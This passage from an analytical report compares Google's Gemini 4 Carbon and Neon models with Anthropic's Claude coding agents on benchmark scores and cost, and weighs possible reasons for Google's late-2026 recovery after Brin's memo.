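In late September, Kavukcuoglu told a conference that the next flagship was close, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, but only its own staff and selected cybersecurity partners could use it. Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon followed in the next seven weeks. Google had released only two flagship models in the five months before the memo became public.

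Carbon was the first to reach the top of a major ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that it scored 59 on the Intelligence Index on October 28, nine points more than Argon and the highest of any model. It led in four of the index's nine tests, but none of those four is mainly about ordinary software development. Google again restricted the model to selected users at launch.

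Carbon came second in coding. For its separate Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis ran Carbon in the command-line version of Antigravity and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Opus finished three points ahead, and also beat Carbon by 56% to 51% on the FrontierCode v1.1 coding test. Artificial Analysis still thought the result stood out, because Google had "historically underperformed in this area".

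Three weeks later, on November 18, Google released Neon to the public. Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced it in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. It ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On the Coding Agent Index, it matched Anthropic's best, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

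| Model and harness | Coding Agent Index, October 28 | Coding Agent Index, November 18 | Cost per task, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon in Antigravity | 59 | 55 | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 62 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Gemini 4 Neon in Antigravity | not yet released | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | not yet released | 58 | $15.47 |

The scores are comparable only within a column. Carbon and Opus 5.5 both lost four points between the two dates, presumably because Artificial Analysis changed the index. Comparing Neon's 59 from November with Opus's 62 from October would wrongly suggest that Google was still behind.

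A one-point lead is best treated as a tie. The difference in cost is much larger. The online shop would pay about $6,900 to run 1,000 jobs of this kind with Neon, $12,600 with Opus 5.5 or $15,500 with Fable 5.2.

Kárník (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon proti Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a similar result from the training company DataCamp, which found that Neon and Fable 5.2 each won about half of the benchmarks. He writes that Neon costs 2.67 times less, but the difference is about 2.3 times based on figures from Artificial Analysis. He may be comparing prices per token, which would overstate Neon's cost advantage if it uses more tokens to do the same job.

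Neon was also a mid-range model, available to anyone through Google's API and to subscribers in Antigravity. In April, programmers who wanted the best coding agent had little reason to try Google, but by late November Google offered them about the same quality at half the price.

### Reasons to doubt that the gap had closed

Some employees were unimpressed with Gemini 4 at first. *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that employees who had used Argon told Bloomberg it did well on benchmarks but disappointed in real work. They said it had trouble with some coding tasks, especially front-end design (the parts of a website that visitors see). At the online shop, such a model might write sound refund code but a confusing checkout page. Two insiders saw signs of "benchmaxxing", or training a model to score well on tests at the expense of being useful.

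Google called the claim that Argon underperformed at coding "inaccurate." *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered the dispute the day after the launch, when hardly anyone outside Google could try the model.

The later results are harder to dismiss as benchmaxxing. Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its Intelligence Index the day before it ranked Carbon first, and most of the new version uses private data, which companies can't easily train on. This is less reassuring about coding, because the Coding Agent Index is a separate ranking. Artificial Analysis had also launched a test with Google DeepMind eight days before it published Neon's scores, but it was frank about Carbon's weaker results, so there is no particular reason to suspect bias.

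Reports from people who used Neon for real work were better than those about Argon. *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (Copes, 2026) describes how another developer, Theo, tried it on real projects, including finding out why a server was slow, diagnosing a bug in Theo's own coding app and making a program smaller and faster. Copes had already given Neon two small coding tasks, a rewriting job and a search through a very long text, and it got everything right.

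Copes also found that Neon's highest effort setting, "xhigh", rarely justifies its cost compared with "high". Artificial Analysis used xhigh for the coding score of 59, so programmers who use high instead may get slightly different results from those in the table. On GDP.pdf, one of the visual reasoning tests, Neon scored higher on high (33.4%) than on xhigh (28.0%).

The comparison also has gaps. Artificial Analysis compared Neon's coding score with those of Anthropic's agents but gave none for OpenAI's Codex, which Brin may also have had in mind. It tested each model in its own company's harness, which is fair to customers but makes it unclear whether Gemini or Antigravity improved. A tie in November is also weak evidence of how Google compared with the models Anthropic had not released, which in April already included Mythos.

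Google had closed, or very nearly closed, the gap in public coding agents, at least with Anthropic. Brin's broader goal was for models to be the "primary developers" inside Google. The best evidence on whether Google met that goal is the anonymous praise for 3.8 Flash in Jetski and the anonymous complaints about Argon four weeks later.

### What the memo caused

The recovery came after the memo but was not necessarily caused by it. Executives tend to write urgent memos when things are going badly, and a company with Google's money, chips and researchers would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. The top of the rankings also changes often. Carbon was first in late October and had dropped out of the top three by mid-November, partly because Google had released something better.

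Brin's February 2025 memo, which also put coding first, is another reason for caution. Nine months later, Google had an excellent general model, but in April 2026 Brin wrote about an urgent gap in coding agents. This suggests that a memo from him is not enough to fix Gemini's coding.

Several other things changed between April and November, and most of them could explain the improvement.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What would test it |
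| --- | --- | --- |
| A better base model | Gemini 4 did well in evaluations after pretraining | Giving an older base model the same later training |
| More computing power for later training | Google moved chips and researchers to this work in 2026 | Scores for versions trained with different amounts |
| The strike team | Gemini improved at both coding and presentation | Versions trained with and without the team's methods |
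| New leadership | Google released models faster after August | The dates of the main decisions about Gemini 4 |
| A better harness | Neon's best coding score came in Antigravity | Running Neon and Claude in the same harness |
| Brin's order to use agents | Google says agents helped to refine 3.8 Flash | Records of agent use before and after the memo |

Leadership is probably the weakest of these explanations. Google had said by early August that it was already training Gemini 4, so the new arrangement came too late to affect the start of training. It could have affected the later training, which was still unfinished at the start of September. The same applies to Barret Zoph, a former head of post-training at OpenAI whom Google had only recently hired to work on post-training.

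The case for later training is stronger. IT之家 reported that since the start of 2026 Google had been putting more research time and computing power into reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model's successes. Carbon, released only four weeks after Argon, scored nine points higher at the same standard price and almost the same cost per task. Pretraining a new flagship normally takes months, so Google probably got much of that gain by improving the later training of a similar base model. It could also have developed the two models side by side and released the weaker one first.

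This fits the April tests in shared harnesses, which suggested that Gemini's main weakness was its later training. But if Google began moving resources to reinforcement learning early in the year, it may have started before Brin wrote the memo. The memo and the recovery would then both be results of Google noticing the problem.

The strike team explanation has one piece of evidence that the others lack. The team's new task in July was to improve both coding and work such as presentations, and Gemini later improved at both. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Carbon's rating for presentation was 293 points higher than Argon's. Neon then took first place in that category from Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, the rating measures how well a model presents its output in general, so it only roughly matches the team's task. Other people at Google may also have been working on the same thing.

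Brin's order to use internal agents is the hardest part to assess. It could have helped if Gemini engineers found and fixed faults in their agents, or if their long jobs produced useful training data, but Google has not published an example of either. The agent loops behind 3.8 Flash show that the company used agents on Gemini, but its researchers had good reasons to build those loops without an order. Google also gave more of its engineers access to Claude in September, which seems inconsistent with a determination to make everyone use its own models.

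Staff complained in particular about Argon's front-end design, which is at least consistent with the order having worked. If Gemini improved because its engineers were using it, it should have improved most at the work they do, such as training code and large internal systems, and least at work they seldom do, and few of them do much front-end design. Training on Google's private code might produce the same pattern, though. So might rewarding a model for passing tests, since a program can check a refund far more easily than it can judge whether a page looks good.

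Google could learn more from its own records by tracking how many long jobs Gemini engineers gave to agents each week, what share of the results they accepted, and how many of the faults they reported led to a change in training. If all three rose soon after the memo and before the new models arrived, the order would deserve some of the credit. If engineers began using the agents for long jobs only once 3.8 Flash appeared, the more likely reason would be that the agents had improved.
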